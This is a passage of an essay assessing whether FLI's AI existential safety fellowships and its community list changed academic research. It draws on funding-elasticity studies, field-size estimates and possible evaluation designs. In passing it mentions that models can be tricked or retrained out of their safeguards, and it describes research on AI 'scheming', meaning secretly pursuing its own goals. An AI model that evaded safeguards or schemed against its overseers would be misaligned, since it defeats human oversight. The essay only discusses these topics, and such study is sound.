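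Buterin feared that spending large sums on big coordinated political campaigns could provoke a backlash and "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. His example was FLI's approach to biological weapons, which he described as building safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or retrain it to remove them. Once that happens, he argued, the next step may be to ban open-source AI, and then to help a single trusted company dominate the world, which would make everyone else an enemy.

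His technical point is sound, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards even by accident. The later steps in his argument are more speculative. Aguirre had told Filan a year earlier that he too feared a concentration of power, whether in a few AI companies, in a government that used AI to suppress dissent, or in AI systems themselves. He favoured strict licensing for the most powerful systems and almost no requirements for small or narrow ones. An outside party would check a system's safety before release, much as regulators do for aircraft and drugs. Such a scheme needn't lead to a monopoly, but it would be hard to apply to a powerful model that anyone can download and alter, and Buterin's worry is strongest for those models.

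CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports Buterin's account of FLI's justification, which was that the arrival of AGI had changed the situation since 2021 and that FLI needed to counter the lobbying money of large AI companies. Buterin prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves, and had recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems. But he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement FLI supported about keeping humans in charge and preventing AI from concentrating power. FLI has kept his name on the fellowships.

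### No applications in autumn 2026

FLI took no fellowship applications in autumn 2026. It wrote on its fellowship pages that it was pausing "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction", had no timeline to share, and wanted prospective applicants to plan accordingly. It also said it was immensely proud of its fellows, who had advanced important research and joined leading institutions. The notice didn't mention Buterin's criticism, the pledge or a shortage of money.

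The last deadlines before the pause were 21 November 2025 for PhD students and 5 January 2026 for postdocs, so judging by its known dates, the pledge had apparently been public for only one full round. It will take years to find out whether the pledge changes where fellows work. A student who began five years of funding in 2026 would finish in 2031, and could take a job that triggered the pledge as late as 2033.

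## Whether the definition and the list changed academic research

FLI's definition and its invitation to join the list had been public for about five years when FLI paused its fellowships in autumn 2026. That is as long as FLI funds a PhD, and long enough to ask whether either one changed what academics did.

The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined a term that fits what FLI was doing. Scientists do "boundary work" when they credit their field with selected qualities to distinguish it from other activities. Philosophers had long struggled to say what makes science unique, but Gieryn noticed that people draw the line every day for practical reasons. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation, which funds research for the American government, gives grants to some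 physicists but not to psychics.

People draw a field's boundaries in different places depending on what they want. One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who campaigned for public money. Tyndall stressed useful facts when he compared science with religion, but abstract theory when he compared it with engineering, because mechanics had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from scientists. FLI has likewise used "existential safety" in different senses for its fellows, its list and the companies it grades.

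Gieryn expected specialties within science to do boundary work too, often to keep authority and money from rivals. That is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping. FLI's version is mild, since FLI describes the harm reduction it excludes as valuable, whereas the scientists Gieryn described dismissed their rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur". But other people don't have to accept such a boundary, so FLI's would have succeeded only if academics learned from it which research counts as existential safety and acted on that.

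Researchers could have responded to the definition by changing what they studied, or only what they called it. FLI may also have changed neither and only helped existing researchers find one another. A list of 64 professors would look much the same in all three cases, so each needs its own evidence.

### Finding one another

The best direct evidence is about how people in the field met. One member of the community, who also helped review PhD fellowship applications, posted a short note thanking FLI for the list and the fellowships. Before the list existed, according to this member, people looking for academics in the field had to rely on hard-to-find spreadsheets that didn't make clear which problems the researchers were interested in, or whether they wanted to be known for working on them. Through FLI, the member also met someone to apply for postdoctoral grants with, and thought they would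 probably not have met otherwise, but the member ended up postponing the plan.

This is one person's thank-you note, so it can't show how often such meetings happen or lead to research. It is still credible about the member's own experience, and the benefit is easy to believe because a researcher far from Berkeley or London rarely meets others by chance. The member thought the list helped such people most.

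The member also believed that the list improved the field's reputation by showing that academics consider the problem important and think they can make progress on it. That claim is harder to accept on a member's word, because it depends on what academics who did not join think, and someone would have to ask them.

The member reviewed applications, found most of them outstanding, and concluded that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards. But the applications came from only a handful of universities, which suggests that FLI mostly reached students who were already close to this research, and that its text did not persuade students in new places to take up the subject. Strong applicants for any fellowship, however, tend to cluster at famous universities.

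### Who else used FLI's text

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Harvard both forwarded FLI's funding call to their researchers, but this is not evidence that either university used the definition to decide which of its own research counted as existential safety.

People who needed to define or count the field seem mostly not to have used FLI's definition or list. Burden and colleagues took the definition in their history of the field from Critch, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found safety papers by searching for keywords. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated how many people work in the field from a list of known organisations, using team pages, LinkedIn and published work to judge the size of each. FLI's list could have helped, because a count of organisations can easily miss a professor who works on the subject in an ordinary computer science department.

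Other small institutes have had more influence on researchers' vocabulary. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that two early ones, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shaped the core ideas about AI risk by writing most of the influential early articles. Terms they emphasised, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it), are still widely used. Researchers need such terms to state their problems, while hardly anyone except applicants needs FLI's rules about what counts as AI existential safety research.

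Career advice probably reaches students earlier than FLI does. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which asked people, without prompting, to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named university groups, 20% the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These figures are for programmes that Coefficient Giving supported, so they don't measure FLI's influence. But a student who joins a campus group as an undergraduate may well have chosen her subject before she applies for a PhD.

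### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Economists have studied how much money it takes to move scientists to new topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and invites applications. Myers compared the topic of each invitation with what scientists had already published, and looked at who applied.

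Scientists overwhelmingly applied to funding calls that resembled their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected whether a scientist pursued it roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less.

Myers then estimated how much money it would take to move scientists further from their previous work. According to the abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation would take four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called this shift "qualitatively small" in the draft. An online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and might next test a dengue vaccine in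 the same species. A funder would have to offer her about four times as much to work instead on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

FLI offers a professor on its list far less than this, only a little travel money and the chance of a funded student. If AI scientists were as reluctant to change research direction as medical scientists, almost no established professor would do so for FLI's offer.

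AI researchers probably need less money to change topics, though. Myers notes that single pieces of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost more than $100,000, whereas someone who moves from image recognition to interpretability can often keep using the same computers. Switching is also hard partly because of what scientists know and enjoy, which would apply in any field. Even if moving an AI professor cost only a tenth as much, or $100,000 a year, that would be more than FLI pays a postdoc.

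The comparison is weakest for students. Myers studied scientists with a record of publications, while a new PhD student may have written one paper or none. She has little expertise to abandon, and her adviser's grants might otherwise determine her subject. FLI was therefore sensible to offer money at this stage of a career, when a fellowship could make a large difference to her even if the same sum would barely interest her adviser.

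It is less clear how often that money was decisive. Jenner had worked on reward models before FLI funded him, and the five fellows whom Open Philanthropy also supported could probably have studied existential safety without FLI. The money would more clearly have been decisive for existing students whose other funding didn't allow such work, but FLI doesn't identify them.

A funder can help without changing what researchers want to study. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. FLI might likewise have helped mainly by letting good students finish work they already wanted to do.

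### New labels for old work

A professor can relabel their research in an afternoon, so small rewards are much more likely to change what academics call their research than the research itself. Some people on FLI's list describe work they began long before FLI had a definition.

Something similar happened with "mechanistic interpretability", which tries to work out the exact mechanisms inside a neural network. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* cites a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models. Some academics in the older field of natural language processing embraced this fashionable subject because so many students wanted advisers in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe explained the attraction drily: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

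Academics can also take a funder's money and ignore its ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Some computer science professors used money from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, to take a semester off teaching. They thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". FLI makes this harder for fellows by requiring applicants to explain why they care about existential safety, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove that their research has changed.

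A new label isn't necessarily dishonest, and it could eventually change a professor's research. Once FLI lists her under "existential safety", students who care about the subject will write to her, and some will bring projects she wouldn't have thought of. This effect is plausible, but confirming it would require examining the later work of particular laboratories, which the members' profiles don't cover.

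David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra compared this attitude to suspicion of someone trying to recruit you to their religion. She said safety research is now a "super, super hot topic", and that computer science departments have plenty of students who want to do it.

Transformer attributes the change to the idea of transformative AI becoming mainstream, which is a better explanation than FLI's list. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, while FLI's list grew at a steady pace. If the list had caused the change, it should have grown faster as the subject became popular. The list may still have helped a little, since it is easier to admit to an unusual worry when dozens of professors have already done so.

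### The community outside the university

In their 2024 paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and her colleagues give a broader account of how people came to agree on what AI safety research is. They began the paper because Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to give a small, close-knit community much more influence. They treated this group as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and analysed the places where it produces that knowledge.

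A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the four activities they chose: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Each can bring people into the community and teach them what it considers a good question. A student might join a campus group, read forecasts that AI will soon surpass people, and then learn on a forum which research problems seem urgent. By the time she applied for a fellowship, she would know roughly what belongs in the field. Members then take these ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

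Published definitions are not among the four mechanisms. On this account, a definition might add little because it would mostly confirm what applicants had already learned elsewhere. Ahmed and her colleagues describe the community but don't measure how many people each mechanism recruited, so they can't rule out that FLI's fellowships mattered to some members.

Ahmed remembers asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt and his fund closed, but the community kept growing. Since the community survived the loss of such a large funder, it probably didn't need FLI's much smaller programme either. But other donors remained, so this doesn't show that money in general was unimportant.

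Transformer argues that the community gave up much of the outside criticism and public trust that universities provide when it built its own institutions. Researchers who expected AI to change the world within a few years didn't want to wait for journals, so they set up non-profits and training programmes and published on their own forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A few ideas could also dominate more easily, because funders and researchers often live in the same cities and know one another socially.

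One example in the article is research on "scheming", which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of critics compared this research to attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers were too ready to see the results they hoped for. The critics wanted stricter evidence because they took the danger of scheming seriously.

The Transformer article relies largely on interviews and discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field. The article's argument holds up reasonably well, though academic review is a weaker safeguard in machine learning than in many sciences. The article itself reports that overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT, and that one leading conference had to condemn the practice.

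FLI's fellowships work against this separation because every fellow needs a university and a supervisor. A student who has to satisfy a thesis committee will meet people who don't share her assumptions, and may have to drop a claim that would have been accepted on a forum. This could be the programme's most useful effect on academic research, and it comes more from the adviser rule than from the definition. The definition may slightly increase the separation by favouring applicants who already believe that AI is an existential danger. FLI is willing to fund critics of existing research agendas, which reduces that problem if such critics apply.

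### Twenty-one fellows in a growing field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. FLI's 21 fellows equal about 3.5% of the technical figure, but that figure may not include many of them because the analysis counts people by organisation. It also estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year, or about 125 people, while FLI has added about four fellows a year.

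The estimate is rough, because its writer judged the size of many organisations by intuition after looking at their websites. A commenter pointed out that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current figure might be 50–100% too low for the same reason. The writer replied that part of the revision came from a simpler model in which each organisation had always been as large as it is now. If the commenter is right, the technical field had 900 to 1,200 people, and the number of fellows equals about 2% of that.

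FLI's funding is also small by the field's standards. Stipends for all 17 PhD fellows total $3.4 million over five years, excluding tuition. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024.

A head count can understate a PhD programme's effect, because some students become professors. Zhijing Jin, for example, now has her own laboratory. If a few more fellows had careers like hers, the fellowships would matter more to universities than one would expect from 21 students. But at this scale, FLI can't have been the main reason academic safety research grew.

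### Comparisons that would show an effect

The fairest test would compare fellows with applicants whom FLI narrowly rejected. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so people just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, and a later difference in their research would probably be due to the fellowship. FLI has the names and presumably the scores, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

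A Swedish study shows what such a test might find. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) examined 21 calls for research on chosen topics, which drew 1,234 applications and led to 152 grants. They used software to score how closely the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers, published from five years before the call to five years after, matched its text. They then compared the change in applicants' scores with the change among similar scientists who hadn't applied.

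Applicants moved towards the topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants did. Rejected applicants moved almost as far as winners, and the difference was not statistically significant. Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, which they pursue with other funding if they are rejected. Some applicants may have been moving towards the topic anyway, and matching on past papers can't fully rule that out. In Myers's American data, by contrast, winners did move towards the topic but drifted away again after a few years.

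If the Swedish result applied to FLI, the call for applications would have had more influence than the awards. FLI turned down roughly 90 applicants in its first round, each of whom had spent time working out how their research might reduce existential risk. A study that counted only fellows would leave out any effect on these applicants. Comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the effect either, because both would have changed their research, so the study would also need to include similar students who never applied.

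The small number of fellows is another obstacle. Suppose 17 of the 21 fellows were still working on existential safety after five years, compared with 13 of 21 narrowly rejected applicants. The gap would be 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so chance could easily explain it. FLI would need several times as many fellows, or a much larger gap, to be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance.

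The community list is easier to study because it is public. Someone could use old copies of the page to estimate when each member joined, then compare members' papers before and after that date with those of similar professors who never joined. The comparison group is needed because interest in AI safety rose everywhere during these years. There seems to be no such study of FLI's members. Such work is rare for any funder, and Mancuso and Broström knew of only one earlier study, by Myers, with evidence on whether researchers who win targeted grants move towards the grant's topic.

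Their text-matching method could count new labels as new research. If the student with the recidivism model added two sentences about deceptive AI to her abstract, the software would score her work as closer to FLI's definition, even though she had run the same experiments. To avoid this, readers who know the field would have to judge the methods and results with the introductions removed.

To learn whether the list led to introductions, FLI could add a question to the PhD fellows' annual reports about how they met their advisers and co-authors. Outsiders could count how many pairs of members wrote their first paper together after both had joined, and compare that with pairs of similar researchers who weren't on the list.
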